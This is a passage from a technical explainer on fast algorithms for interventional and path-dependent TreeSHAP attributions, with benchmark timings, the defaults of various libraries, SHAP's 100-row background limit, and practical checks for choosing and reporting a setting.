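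FastPD, the algorithm from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, stores a different summary. Its first phase, augmentation, starts at the root with a list of all background rows. When a path reaches a split on a new feature, FastPD makes two versions of each list, one that treats the feature as absent and keeps only the rows that go towards the next node, and one that treats it as known and keeps every row in the list. This produces four lists at the leaf of Tree A with output 10.

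| Known features | Tests that background rows must pass | Rows on the list | Contribution to v(S) for the row (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | X1 and X2 | 40 | 4 |
| X1 | X2 | 50 | 5 |
| X2 | X1 | 50 | 5 |
| X1 and X2 | none | 100 | 10 |

The second phase, evaluation, walks through the tree for an explained row and a coalition as the path-dependent recursion does, but at each leaf it reaches, it multiplies the output by the length of the matching list divided by R instead of by a product of cover ratios. The results, shown in the last column of the table, are the interventional values from earlier. This phase uses only the lengths of the lists, so FastPD can discard the lists themselves to save memory.

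PLTreeSHAP computes only the changes in v when a feature joins a coalition. FastPD computes v(S) itself, so it can also produce partial dependence plots and interactions of every order with almost no extra computation. But it takes O(2ᴰ⁺ᶠ(n + R)) time per tree, where F is the number of distinct features in the tree. F can be much larger than the depth, because different branches can use different features. In the XGBoost models that *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* examines, trees of depth 5 or 6 split on 15 to 25 features on average. With 25 features there are 33 million coalitions per tree, so computing v for all of them would be slow.

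FastPD's own speed test avoids this problem because its data have only seven features. The test used an XGBoost ensemble of 20 trees of depth 5, on a machine with two Intel Xeon Gold 6230 processors and 192 GB of memory. The same rows served as explained rows and background data.

| Method | 1,000 rows | 8,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on every mixed row | 217 s | 13,722 s |
| Standard interventional TreeSHAP | 4.86 s | 295 s |
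| PLTreeSHAP and FastPD | 0.16 to 0.18 s | 1.26 s |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.016 s | 0.09 s |

With eight times as many rows, the standard interventional algorithm takes 61 times as long, while the two new methods take about eight times as long. At 8,000 rows they are 234 times faster than the standard algorithm, but still 14 times slower than the path-dependent one. For many users this hardly matters, because the path-dependent algorithm takes a tenth of a second and the new methods take just over a second.

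### Grouping the explained rows as well

Woodelf, the algorithm from *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, also groups the rows being explained. For each leaf, it gives every row a decision pattern, a string with one bit for each test on the path to that leaf. The bit is 1 if the row passes the test and 0 if it fails. Woodelf takes four steps for each leaf.

1. It finds the pattern of every background row and calculates the share of rows with each pattern.
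2. For every pair of an explained pattern and a background pattern, it works out which features must be known and which must be absent for a mixed row to reach the leaf. The weights for p known and q absent features then give the leaf's contribution to each feature.
3. For each explained pattern, it averages these contributions over the background patterns, weighted by their shares.
4. It looks up the pattern of each explained row in the resulting table and adds the entries to that row's attributions.

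The table below is the step 3 table for the leaf of Tree A that outputs 10. The other leaves output 0, so it contains the complete interventional attributions for every possible row.

| Tests the explained row passes | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 3 | 3 |
| X1 only | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| X2 only | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| neither | −2 | −2 |

Woodelf can also compute path-dependent values, with a change only to step 1. It multiplies cover ratios instead of measuring the share of each background pattern. It uses the ratio for each test passed and 1 minus the ratio for each test failed. In Tree A, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.8.

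| Tests the background row passes | Share in the data | Product of cover ratios |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| X1 only | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| X2 only | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

The last two values in the product column are in the wrong order because the product applies 0.8, the share of rows with X2 = 1 among those with X1 = 1, to rows with X1 = 0 as well. With these shares, the attributions for the row (1,1) are 4.5 and 1.5, the path-dependent values. The settings differ only in this column, and computing the correct shares takes one pass over the background data.

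The measured times for models with 100 trees of depth 6 are consistent with this. The tests ran on Google Colab with 50 GB of memory. The CPU runs used no parallel processing, and the GPU runs used an A100. The fraud dataset has 472,432 background rows, and the intrusion dataset has 4.9 million.

| Data and hardware | Woodelf, path-dependent | Woodelf, interventional | PLTreeSHAP, interventional |
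|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, CPU | 6 s | 12 s | 245 s |
| Fraud, GPU | 3.3 s | 10 s | |
| Intrusion, CPU | 96 s | 162 s | 44 min |
| Intrusion, GPU | 3.3 s | 16 s | |

On the CPU, interventional values take about twice as long to compute as path-dependent values. On the intrusion data, Woodelf took 162 seconds to compute interventional values for 3 million rows against 5 million background rows, while the SHAP package took 51 minutes to compute only path-dependent values. Woodelf's 16-fold improvement over PLTreeSHAP is approximate because PLTreeSHAP ran on a LightGBM model and Woodelf on an XGBoost model, though both models had the same number of trees and maximum depth.

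### The price of depth

At each leaf, Woodelf computes the contributions for all pairs of patterns that can reach it. A pair can reach the leaf if, for each feature on the path, both rows pass, only the explained row passes, or only the background row passes, so a path with D different features has 3ᴰ pairs. Woodelf's total running time is O(RTL + nTLD + TL3ᴰD), where the exponential term doesn't depend on n, unlike in PLTreeSHAP. With few rows to explain or very deep trees, computing these contributions can take longer than the rest of the calculation, and PLTreeSHAP or the SHAP package may be faster. Woodelf also holds the results for all leaves of a tree in memory at once.

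Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, replace the factor 3ᴰ with 2ᴰD. For one leaf and one feature's attribution, they arrange the contributions in a matrix M with a row for each explained pattern and a column for each background pattern. If the patterns are sorted by whether they fail or pass the first feature on the path, the matrix has four blocks:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0 & M_a\\ M_k & M_k+M_a\end{pmatrix}$$

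The top left block is zero because no mixed row reaches the leaf if both rows fail. In the top right block only the background row passes, so the first feature must be absent. In the bottom left block only the explained row passes, so the feature must be known. In the bottom right block both rows pass, so a mixed row can reach the leaf whether the feature is known or absent. Since Shapley values are linear, this block is the sum of the top right and bottom left blocks.

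Step 3 of Woodelf multiplies M by the shares of the background patterns. Let f₀ be the shares of patterns that fail the first feature and f₁ the shares of those that pass it. Then

$$M\begin{pmatrix}f_0\\ f_1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}M_a f_1\\ M_k(f_0+f_1)+M_a f_1\end{pmatrix}$$

The right side needs only two half-size products, M_a f₁ and M_k(f₀ + f₁), whereas direct multiplication would need three, one for each non-zero block. Both smaller matrices have the same structure, so the step can be repeated for every feature on the path. At depth 12, this reduces the number of operations from 531,441 to about 49,000. Woodelf-HD also saves memory by processing one leaf at a time and discarding that leaf's tables afterwards.

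The tests used the fraud data and LightGBM models with 100 trees of up to 2,024 leaves each. They ran on Google Colab with 50 GB of memory. The tests in the last column also used a T4 graphics card.

| Tree depth | PLTreeSHAP | Woodelf | Woodelf-HD, CPU | Woodelf-HD, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s | 18 s |
| 9 | 39 min | 84 s | 47 s | 44 s |
| 12 | 3.8 h | 58 min | 104 s | 99 s |
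| 15 | 12.8 h (estimate) | 36 h (estimate) | 285 s | 171 s |
| 18 | out of memory | out of memory | 24 min | 4.6 min |
| 21 | out of memory | out of memory | 3 h | 12 min |

The 33-fold speed-up at depth 12 is calculated from two measured times. The 162-fold speed-up at depth 15 is less certain because it relies on a PLTreeSHAP time extrapolated from a single tree.

Depths like these are common in practice. *WOODELF-HD* cites a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13. By default, LightGBM splits whichever leaf would reduce the loss most and sets no limit on depth. Filom and colleagues trained LightGBM models with at most 60 leaves per tree, and the trees still had average depths of 8 to 13.

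Woodelf-HD merges repeated tests on a feature, so the number of patterns at a leaf depends on how many different features are on its path. The California house price model has depth 20 but at most 8 different features on any path, so each leaf has at most 256 patterns. A model for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, has paths with up to 48 different features. That allows 2⁴⁸ patterns, or about 280 trillion, which is too many to list.

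We don't yet know whether this exponential term is necessary. Wettenstein and colleagues say the ultimate goal is to find an algorithm for the interventional setting that is linear in n + R and polynomial in depth, or to prove that none exists.

### Why CatBoost models need no background pass

CatBoost's symmetric trees make the background pass unnecessary. Every level of such a tree uses a single split, so the leaf a row reaches reveals its outcome on every split in the tree. If an explained row is in leaf a and a background row is in leaf u, then a, u and the coalition determine the leaf of any mixed row. All background rows in the same leaf are therefore interchangeable, and the algorithm can read the number of training rows in each leaf from the stored leaf weights.

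The symmetric tree that computes 10·X2 by splitting on X1 and then X2 has four leaves, with weights of 40 for (0,0), 10 for (0,1), 10 for (1,0) and 40 for (1,1). To find v({1}) for the row (1,1), the interventional method takes X1 from that row and X2 from each leaf in turn. The output is 10 for the leaves (0,1) and (1,1), which hold half of the training rows, so v({1}) = 5 and X1 gets an attribution of 0 instead of the 1.5 from the path-dependent recursion.

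*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* turns this into an explicit formula for the Shapley values. The formula adds up contributions over pairs of leaves, with the same weights for p known and q absent features as in the interventional algorithm. It has two sums, each with at most 3ᴰ⁻¹ terms. An algorithm based on the formula precomputes the attributions for every leaf of every tree and stores them in tables. To explain a row, it only has to find the row's leaf in each tree and add up the stored attributions, which takes O(T log L) time.

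Filom and colleagues timed this on a machine with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory. Their largest CatBoost model has 1,000 trees of depth 8 and was trained on 10 million simulated particle collisions. Building the tables, which take up 32 MB, took 19 seconds with multithreading. Explaining 100 rows then took 0.068 seconds, about 0.7 milliseconds per row, with all 10 million training rows as the background. If the population changes but the trees stay the same, the user can update the leaf weights and rebuild the tables.

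After this preparation, explaining a row takes far less work than with the original path-dependent algorithm. The speedup comes from using tables, and path-dependent attributions could be tabulated too, because they are also constant within each leaf of a symmetric tree. Preparation time still grows exponentially with depth, at about 6ᴰ per tree, but CatBoost's documentation recommends depths of 6 to 10. For trees that aren't symmetric, the formula needs row counts for cells smaller than the leaves, so it generally requires a pass over background data.

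### How the path-dependent setting became faster

*Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) speeds up the original algorithm in two ways. A coalition contributes nothing at a leaf if it contains a feature whose test the explained row fails, so version 1 tracks only coalitions of features whose tests the row passes. If the row passes half the tests on average, the lists are half as long and there are about half as many UNWIND steps. In theory this cuts the work to a quarter, but in practice version 1 is about 1.5 times as fast.

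Version 2 stores the sums that UNWIND would calculate, one for each subset of the features on a path, and looks them up for every explained row. This resembles what the interventional methods do with background data, and its tables also grow as 2ᴰ. According to Yang, the tables are worthwhile when there are more than 2ᴰ⁺¹/D rows to explain, which means at least 22 rows at depth 6 and 2,341 at depth 14.

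The tests used random forests with 100 trees and explained 10,000 rows on a single core. On the Adult income data with a maximum tree depth of 12, the original algorithm took 480 seconds, version 1 took 334 and version 2 took 161. At depth 16, the times were 1,806, 1,225 and 828 seconds, and version 2 needed almost 1 GB for its tables. Yang was motivated by industrial use, where explaining 20 million rows with 400 trees of depth 12 could take 15 hours on a 100-core server. Yang expects version 2 to cut this to about 5 hours.

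Linear TreeSHAP, which Yu, Bifet, Read and Xu published in 2022, reduces the original D² to D without such tables. It represents the coalitions at a leaf as a polynomial. The leaf of Tree A with output 10 has a starting contribution of 4 and factors of 2 for X1 and 1.25 for X2, so its polynomial is

$$G(y)=4\,(2+y)(1.25+y)=10+13y+4y^2$$

Its coefficients are v({1,2}) = 10, v({1}) + v({2}) = 13 and v(∅) = 4, the leaf's total contributions for coalitions of two, one and no features. Dividing by (2 + y) removes X1 and leaves 5 + 4y. Both coefficients have a Shapley weight of 1/2, so X1 gets (2 − 1) × (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The method is fast because it can combine the polynomials of neighbouring leaves before this last step.

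The weakness of Linear TreeSHAP is rounding error. It stores each polynomial as its values at chosen points and has to convert these back into a weighted sum of coefficients. Such conversions can magnify small errors enormously when the polynomial has a high degree. TreeGrad-Shap, a later method by Li, Yu and Low, avoids this problem.

GPUTreeShap, by Mitchell et al., runs the original calculation on a graphics card. It treats every path from root to leaf as a separate task and packs tasks of different lengths together to keep the card's processors busy. In the Woodelf tests, it computed path-dependent values in 0.9 seconds for the fraud data and 7.9 seconds for the intrusion data. It cannot handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

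Quadrature-TreeSHAP starts from a different way of writing the Shapley value. Suppose that every other feature is known with probability p, independently of the rest. A feature's Shapley value is its expected effect under this rule, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. For X1 in Tree A,

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1 4\,(2-1)\,\bigl[(1-p)+1.25p\bigr]\,dp=\int_0^1 (4+p)\,dp=4.5$$

The bracket is the average of X2's multiplier, which is 1 if X2 is absent and 1.25 if it is known. A path with d different features has one such bracket for each of the other d − 1 features, so the function to be integrated is a polynomial of degree d − 1.

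Quadrature calculates an integral from a weighted sum of the function's values at a few points. With eight points, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, the variant used here, is exact for polynomials up to degree 15, and therefore for paths with up to 16 different features. For longer paths it is an approximation, but Wettenstein and colleagues find that using more than eight points brings no visible improvement in Quadrature-TreeSHAP, because the remaining error is smaller than the rounding error of the output. In their test on Fashion-MNIST, the original algorithm became inaccurate beyond depth 32, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP remained stable.

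With a fixed number of points, the work at each node no longer grows with depth. Eight points also suit modern processors, which can apply the same operation to several numbers at once. The following times are for explaining 1,000 rows on an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor and a Tesla V100 graphics card.

| XGBoost model | Trees | Depth | TreeSHAP, CPU | Quadrature, CPU | GPUTreeShap | Quadrature, GPU |
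|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,000 | 16 | 7.8 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s | 0.6 s |
| California house prices | 1,000 | 16 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s | 8.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 16 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s | 14.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 52 | 8.3 s | 0.8 s | too deep | 0.4 s |

Across the 12 models tested, the speed-up on the CPU ranges from 1.06 to 10.59, with a median of 3.84. On the GPU, it ranges from 1.84 to 6.95.

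These methods can handle deep trees because the path-dependent contribution of a leaf is a product with one factor per feature. The product determines every combination of passes and failures, so the algorithm never has to list them. Real background data rarely have this structure, so an exact summary has to store the share of each combination. Using the product of cover ratios therefore makes the path-dependent setting fast, but also makes it wrong when features are correlated.

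### Where the difference still matters

The table compares the running times, leaving out constant factors. F is again the number of different features in a tree.

| Algorithm | Setting | Preparation | Explaining n rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP, GPUTreeShap | path-dependent | none | nTLD² |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 2 | path-dependent | TL2ᴰD | nTLD |
| Linear TreeSHAP | path-dependent | none | nTLD |
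| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | path-dependent | none | nTL |
| Original TreeSHAP | interventional | none | nTLR |
| PLTreeSHAP | interventional | RTL | nT3ᴰD |
| FastPD | interventional | RT2ᴰ⁺ᶠ | nT2ᴰ⁺ᶠ |
| Woodelf | interventional | RTL + TL3ᴰD | nTLD |
| Woodelf-HD | interventional | RTL + TL2ᴰD² | nTLD |
| Tables for symmetric trees | interventional | T6ᴰD | nTD |

Speed is no longer a good reason to prefer path-dependent values when the batch of rows is large and the trees are no deeper than about 12. Woodelf-HD took less than two minutes at depth 12 with almost half a million background rows. The exact size of the remaining gap is unclear because neither 2026 paper compares the running times of Quadrature-TreeSHAP and Woodelf-HD on the same model.

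Deep trees with many different features on each path are the clearest exception. Beyond roughly 20 features, Woodelf-HD runs out of time or memory, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP hardly slows down. A user who wants interventional values for such a model can use the original algorithm with a small background. At depth 20, using 100 background rows takes a quarter as many operations as the original path-dependent algorithm, since D² is 400. But it takes about 12 times as much work as Quadrature-TreeSHAP with eight points, and it reintroduces sampling error.

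The number of trees matters less, because it multiplies the computation in both settings. The pass over the background can still be slow, since it visits every leaf of every tree. The Fashion-MNIST model with 10,000 trees has about 3 million leaves, compared with at most 6,400 in the model for the intrusion data. Sampling the background solves this with little loss of accuracy. In the running example, a sample of 100,000 background rows would give a 95% interval of ±0.02 around an attribution of 3.

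A service that explains one prediction at a time cannot spread the preparation over a batch, so it has to keep the tables in memory. For 100 complete trees of depth 6, Woodelf's tables would take about 20 MB. At depth 12 they would need about 160 GB, because there are 64 times as many leaves and each leaf has 64 times as many patterns. Woodelf-HD discards its tables as it goes, which suits a batch but not a live service. CatBoost's symmetric trees don't have this problem. For shallow trees, the original interventional algorithm may be fast enough. With 100 background rows, it took less than 2 milliseconds per row on the intrusion data.

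Greater tree depth adds more computing time when the user also wants interactions between features. On the CPU, Woodelf takes 262 seconds to compute all pairwise interactions for the intrusion data in the interventional setting and 193 seconds in the path-dependent setting. For 10,000 rows of the fraud data, Woodelf-HD takes 111 seconds at depth 12 and 2.6 hours at depth 18, and it runs out of memory at depth 21. Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes pairwise interactions 4 to 58 times as fast as the original path-dependent algorithm on the CPU. On the GPU, GPUTreeShap is faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in three of 11 comparisons. For interactions among six features, Quadrature-TreeSHAP is about 1,200 times as fast as TreeSHAP-IQ, an earlier path-dependent method.

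*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) computes exact interactions for interventional games in polynomial time, even for deep trees. But the paper applies this to trees whose inputs indicate only whether each feature is known or absent, which amounts to comparing with a single background row. Averaging over a background dataset would require repeating the calculation for every row.

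The fast interventional methods also lose some information when they merge background rows. Approximating attributions for probabilities and losses requires scaling each comparison by a factor that depends on the background row's total output, which can't be recovered from the counts at a leaf. Computing the confidence interval for sampling error requires the attributions for each background row, but the fast methods return only their mean. Either calculation therefore requires comparing the rows one by one, which makes the running time proportional to n times R again.

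## Choosing and checking a setting in current software

Most tree software returns path-dependent values unless the user supplies background data. Anyone who calls a SHAP function with only a model and the rows to explain is probably getting path-dependent values, perhaps without knowing that there is another setting.

### What each library returns by default

In the SHAP package, the class TreeExplainer computes both kinds of value, and its argument feature_perturbation selects between them. According to SHAP's documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which means interventional if the user passes background data and path-dependent otherwise. The default used to be "interventional", but the package fell back to path-dependent values without background data. If a paper reports only "default settings", readers therefore can't tell which kind of value it used, whichever version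 of SHAP it used.

XGBoost computes SHAP values itself when a user adds pred_contribs=True to an ordinary prediction call. XGBoost's *Prediction*, the relevant manual page, confirms that this option runs Quadrature-TreeSHAP, so the values are path-dependent, and lists no argument for background data. Setting approx_contribs=True gives a rougher approximation. So does the SHAP package's approximate=True, which runs the Saabas method. The latest release notes, XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* (2026), list fixes for SHAP on GPUs but no change of setting.

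LightGBM's built-in values are path-dependent too, as *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* notes. In SHAP's worked example *Census income classification with LightGBM*, the SHAP package calls LightGBM's code, just as it calls XGBoost's code for XGBoost models. CatBoost's function appears to be path-dependent by default, with an optional `reference_data` argument that switches it to the interventional algorithm.

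Two other Python packages select the setting differently. In shapiq, the default mode is "pathdependent", and asking for "interventional" without a reference dataset raises an error. If a user passes a reference dataset without changing the mode, shapiq ignores the data and returns path-dependent values without raising an error, whereas the SHAP package would switch to the interventional setting. Alibi is an explanation library from the company Seldon. According to Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, calling fit() with no data selects the path-dependent setting, and calling it with reference data selects the interventional one. Alibi also stores the name of the setting with every explanation, which makes old results easier to interpret.

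R users mostly get path-dependent values. The plotting package described in *SHAP Plots for 'XGBoost'* (Liu, Just and Mayer) relies on the code inside XGBoost and LightGBM. The latest version of another package, treeshap, dates from April 2026, according to ModelOriented's *NEWS* (2026). It asks for a dataset but appears to use it only to recount the cover at each node, so its values are path-dependent as well.

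| Software | Ordinary call | To get interventional values |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package | path-dependent | pass background data |
| XGBoost | path-dependent | use another package |
| LightGBM | path-dependent | use another package |
| CatBoost | path-dependent | pass reference_data |
| shapiq | path-dependent | set mode="interventional" and pass reference_dataset |
| Alibi | path-dependent | pass reference data to fit() |
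| treeshap (R) | path-dependent, with recounted cover | use another package |

### The background that shrinks to 100 rows

By default, a user who passes 50,000 background rows to the SHAP package gets attributions based on only 100 of them. The package wraps the data in an object called a masker, whose default limit is still 100 rows, according to SHAP's documentation. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* pointed out the limit in 2025, citing issue 3461 on the package's GitHub page.

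The issue is now closed, but the limit remains. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, only added a log message for when the package cuts the data. The message has the level INFO, which Python hides by default, so most people will never see it. The notes for a version 0.53 release candidate, which followed in September, don't mention the limit.

The sampling function also uses a fixed random seed, so running the same script twice selects the same 100 rows and gives identical attributions. This makes the attributions look more certain than they are. In the running example, using 1,000 rows instead of 100 would narrow the 95% interval for X1 from ±0.65 to ±0.21.

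To keep every background row, the user can build a masker with `shap.maskers.Independent`, setting `max_samples` to the number of rows, and pass it to `TreeExplainer` in place of the data. `explainer.data` should then have that many rows. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows.

For larger backgrounds, shapiq is a better choice. If the optional woodelf-explainer package is installed, shapiq uses Woodelf, one of the fast interventional algorithms, when the number of explained rows times the number of background rows is at least 100,000 (for example, 500 explained rows and 200 background rows). Woodelf does not support CatBoost models, so shapiq uses its own slower code for those.

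Alibi warns about backgrounds of more than 1,000 rows and can reduce them by random sampling or k-means clustering. Because Alibi uses the SHAP package, SHAP's limit of 100 rows may still apply to the background that Alibi passes to it.

### Comparisons that change two things at once

Suppose an analyst explains an XGBoost classifier in log-odds, then wants the same chart in probabilities. The SHAP package offers "probability" and "log_loss" outputs only in the interventional setting, so the analyst has to add background data. The second chart differs from the first in both its units and its value function, and a change in the ranking could come from either. Recomputing the log-odds chart in the interventional setting with the same background isolates the effect of the units.

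Units also differ between libraries. The SHAP package returns attributions in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest classifier, because the trees store probabilities, and in log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers. An attribution of 0.3 is large as a probability but modest in log-odds, so only rankings and signs are comparable between the two.

The same problem arises when comparing TreeSHAP with Kernel SHAP or another method that works with any model. These methods usually average over background rows, so a disagreement with path-dependent TreeSHAP is only weak evidence that either implementation is faulty.

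Early stopping causes a less obvious mismatch in XGBoost. Training continues for a while after the model's best round, and the scikit-learn and R interfaces then predict with the trees up to that round. The native Python interface uses all the trees unless the user sets iteration_range. Someone who predicts through scikit-learn or R but computes contributions through the native Python interface, without setting iteration_range, explains a slightly different model from the one in use. The contributions add up to the prediction from all the trees, which can differ from the prediction people receive. Users can detect the mismatch by comparing the two after converting them to the same units.

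The SHAP package has an automatic check of this sum, but it runs only for raw outputs, not for probabilities or losses.

### Which setting for which question

| Question | Value to compute | Background |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model do with its inputs? | interventional | random rows from the population the model serves |
| Why did the lender decline this applicant? | interventional | approved applicants |
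| How do the features relate to the outcome in the data? | conditional, from a separate package | training data, to estimate how features depend on each other |
| Which features deserve a closer look? | path-dependent | none |

The interventional setting suits the first question because it depends only on the model's outputs and always assigns zero to null features. The background should be recent data from where the model is used. If a hospital uses a model that another hospital trained, its own patients are the natural comparison, even though the covers in the trees come from the other hospital's patients.

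To explain why an applicant was declined, the lender should compare them with approved applicants. It should use the same background sample of approved applicants for everyone, so that two people with the same application get the same reasons. Path-dependent values are a poor choice here, as the two nearly tied trees showed. If the top two reasons differ by less than the sampling error, the lender should enlarge the background sample before ranking them.

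Even correct reasons for a decision don't always show which changes would reverse it. In the loan version of Tree A, an applicant with a low income and a poor repayment record gets −5 for each when compared with approved applicants. Fixing only one leaves the score at 0, because the tree requires both a high enough income and a good repayment record. A lender who wants to tell applicants what to change should run the model on the changed application to see whether the decision changes.

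The question about relationships in the data is harder, and neither TreeSHAP setting is enough to answer it fully. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* separates explaining a fitted model from explaining the true function it approximates. An interventional value for the fitted model needs no further assumptions, because the analyst can run the model on any mixed row. For the true function, the data determine the value only if the features are independent or the analyst assumes something about how the function behaves where there are no data.

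An analyst who wants to know what a feature's value reveals about the outcome, including through correlated features, should estimate conditional values. These values describe associations, not the effects of changing a feature in the world. The R package shapr can estimate them in several ways. Two of these are "empirical", which gives more weight to data rows close to the explained one, and "vaeac", which trains a neural network to generate plausible values for the absent features. A recent version of shapr stopped setting a random seed by default, so users now have to set one to get repeatable results.

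The path-dependent setting suits quick screening, such as shortening a list of 300 features, where moderate errors in the attributions do little harm. It needs no background data and is often built into the library, and its global rankings are often close to the interventional ones. But the satellite image benchmark showed exceptions, so a low rank alone does not justify dropping a feature. The safest features to drop are those that no tree splits on. For the others, retraining without the feature and measuring the accuracy shows directly whether it can be dropped, which no attribution does.

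For a person who has a model but no data, path-dependent values are usually the only option, and the explanation should mention this.

### Comparing the two settings on a sample of rows

The quickest check is to compute SHAP values with both settings for a few hundred rows whose predictions will need explaining. The background for this comparison should be training rows, even if the final analysis uses another population, because otherwise the results would mix the effects of the setting and the population.

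A useful first check is to compare the path-dependent and interventional base values. They should be equal if cover is a row count and the background is the whole training set. A difference means that something besides the treatment of absent features has changed. The background may be a small sample, the trees may come from subsamples or weighted rows, or the model may be an XGBoost classifier whose covers are sums of hessians.

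For an XGBoost classifier, the user can remove the last of these causes by passing the training data and setting feature_perturbation to "tree_path_dependent". The SHAP package should then count the rows at each node itself instead of calling XGBoost's code. The limit of 100 rows matters here too, because many nodes in a deep tree would receive no rows. Empty nodes probably caused a bug that SHAP's developers fixed in version 0.51.0, in which small background datasets made path-dependent values come out as "not a number".

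The next check is to count the rows in which the most important feature differs between the settings. With 500 randomly chosen rows, a share of 10% has a 95% interval of about ±2.6 percentage points. If none of the 500 rows differ, the true share is very likely below 0.6%. Counting sign changes requires a threshold, because an attribution can easily change from 0.01 to −0.01 without misleading anyone. Including only attributions that are at least a tenth of the row's largest in absolute value, in both settings, leaves the changes a reader would notice.

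If the settings agree, the choice between them makes little practical difference for rows like these, and the faster one will do. The attributions may still be wrong for the question, though, and the agreement does not extend to interactions. If the settings disagree, which one to trust depends on the question, as in the table above.

### Doubling the background

The second check applies only to interventional values. It is to explain the sample with 100 background rows, add another 100 and explain it again, then keep doubling the number of rows until the values change too little to matter.

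It is possible to say how small the changes should be. Let s be the standard deviation of a feature's single-row attributions. If the larger background of 2R rows contains the smaller one of R rows, then

$$\text{typical change}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2R}}=\text{standard error with } 2R \text{ rows}$$

The size of the last change is a rough estimate of the remaining error. For X1 in the running example, going from 100 to 200 rows typically changes the attribution by 0.23, and the result at 200 rows is typically off by the same amount. A single small change can happen by chance, so it is better to check several features and repeat the whole sequence with another random selection of rows.

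If the changes don't get smaller, the package is most likely still cutting the data to 100 rows. Each larger dataset then yields a different random 100 rows, so the attributions keep changing by about the same amount.

This check measures only sampling error, not whether the background suits the question. It can also give misleading results when the data contains a rare but influential group, like the one in Merrick and Taly's income model. If a group makes up 0.44% of the data, a sample of 100 rows has a 64% chance of containing nobody from it. If such a group matters, the analyst should include it deliberately and weight it by its real share of the data.

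### Refitting the model

The last check, which takes the most computing time, is to train the model five or ten more times with different random seeds, keeping the background and the explained rows fixed, and measure how much the predictions and attributions vary between models. Changing the seed has no effect if training involves no randomness, which is normally the case in XGBoost when every tree uses all rows and all features. Each refit then needs a resampled training set.

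Attributions can move a lot in opposite directions while the prediction stays the same. The useful comparison is between the path-dependent and interventional settings across the same refits.

| What changes between two fits | Prediction for (1,1) | Path-dependent X1, X2 | Interventional X1, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A becomes Tree B | 10, then 10 | 4.5, 1.5, then 1.5, 4.5 | 3, 3, then 3, 3 |
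| 10·X1 becomes 10·X2 (single-split trees) | 10, then 10 | 5, 0, then 0, 5 | 5, 0, then 0, 5 |

In the first line, only the order of the splits has changed, and only the path-dependent values change. In the second, the new model uses a different input, and the values from both settings correctly reflect this. The two models make the same prediction for (1,1) but disagree on the 20 training rows where X1 and X2 differ. Detecting such a change therefore requires comparing predictions over the whole dataset, not just for the explained row.

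If models make nearly the same predictions on every real row but have different interventional attributions, they probably differ on rows that mix values from real rows and do not occur in the data. This suggests that the data cannot show which of several correlated features matters. Reporting those features as a group is then more honest than choosing the one that happened to get the largest attribution.

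Attributions can be stable across refits and still be unfaithful to the model. If every refit puts the same feature at the root, the path-dependent values can be wrong in the same direction each time, and only comparing the two settings could reveal the error.

### What to report

"We computed SHAP values with TreeExplainer" does not identify a quantity. A lender could instead write something like this:

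> The SHAP values are interventional and were computed with shap 0.52.0. They explain the log-odds of approval from an XGBoost 3.4.1 classifier. The background is a random sample of 2,000 approved applications from 2025. The base value is 1.84. Doubling the background changed no attribution by more than 0.02. Path-dependent values gave a different top feature for 6% of 500 test rows.

For path-dependent values, the report should describe the cover instead of the background data, such as whether it is a row count or a sum of hessians. Anyone publishing a feature ranking should also say whether it averages absolute attributions over rows, which rows were used, and which features are strongly correlated.

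Version numbers matter because some releases correct wrong attributions. SHAP 0.47.1 fixed attributions for rows with missing data in models from newer versions of scikit-learn, and 0.52.0 corrected offsets in the sums for multiclass XGBoost models on graphics cards. XGBoost 3.1.1 corrected contributions in models that have a separate starting value for each output. A reader who knows the version and can't reproduce a published attribution can check for such a bug before suspecting the setting or the data.
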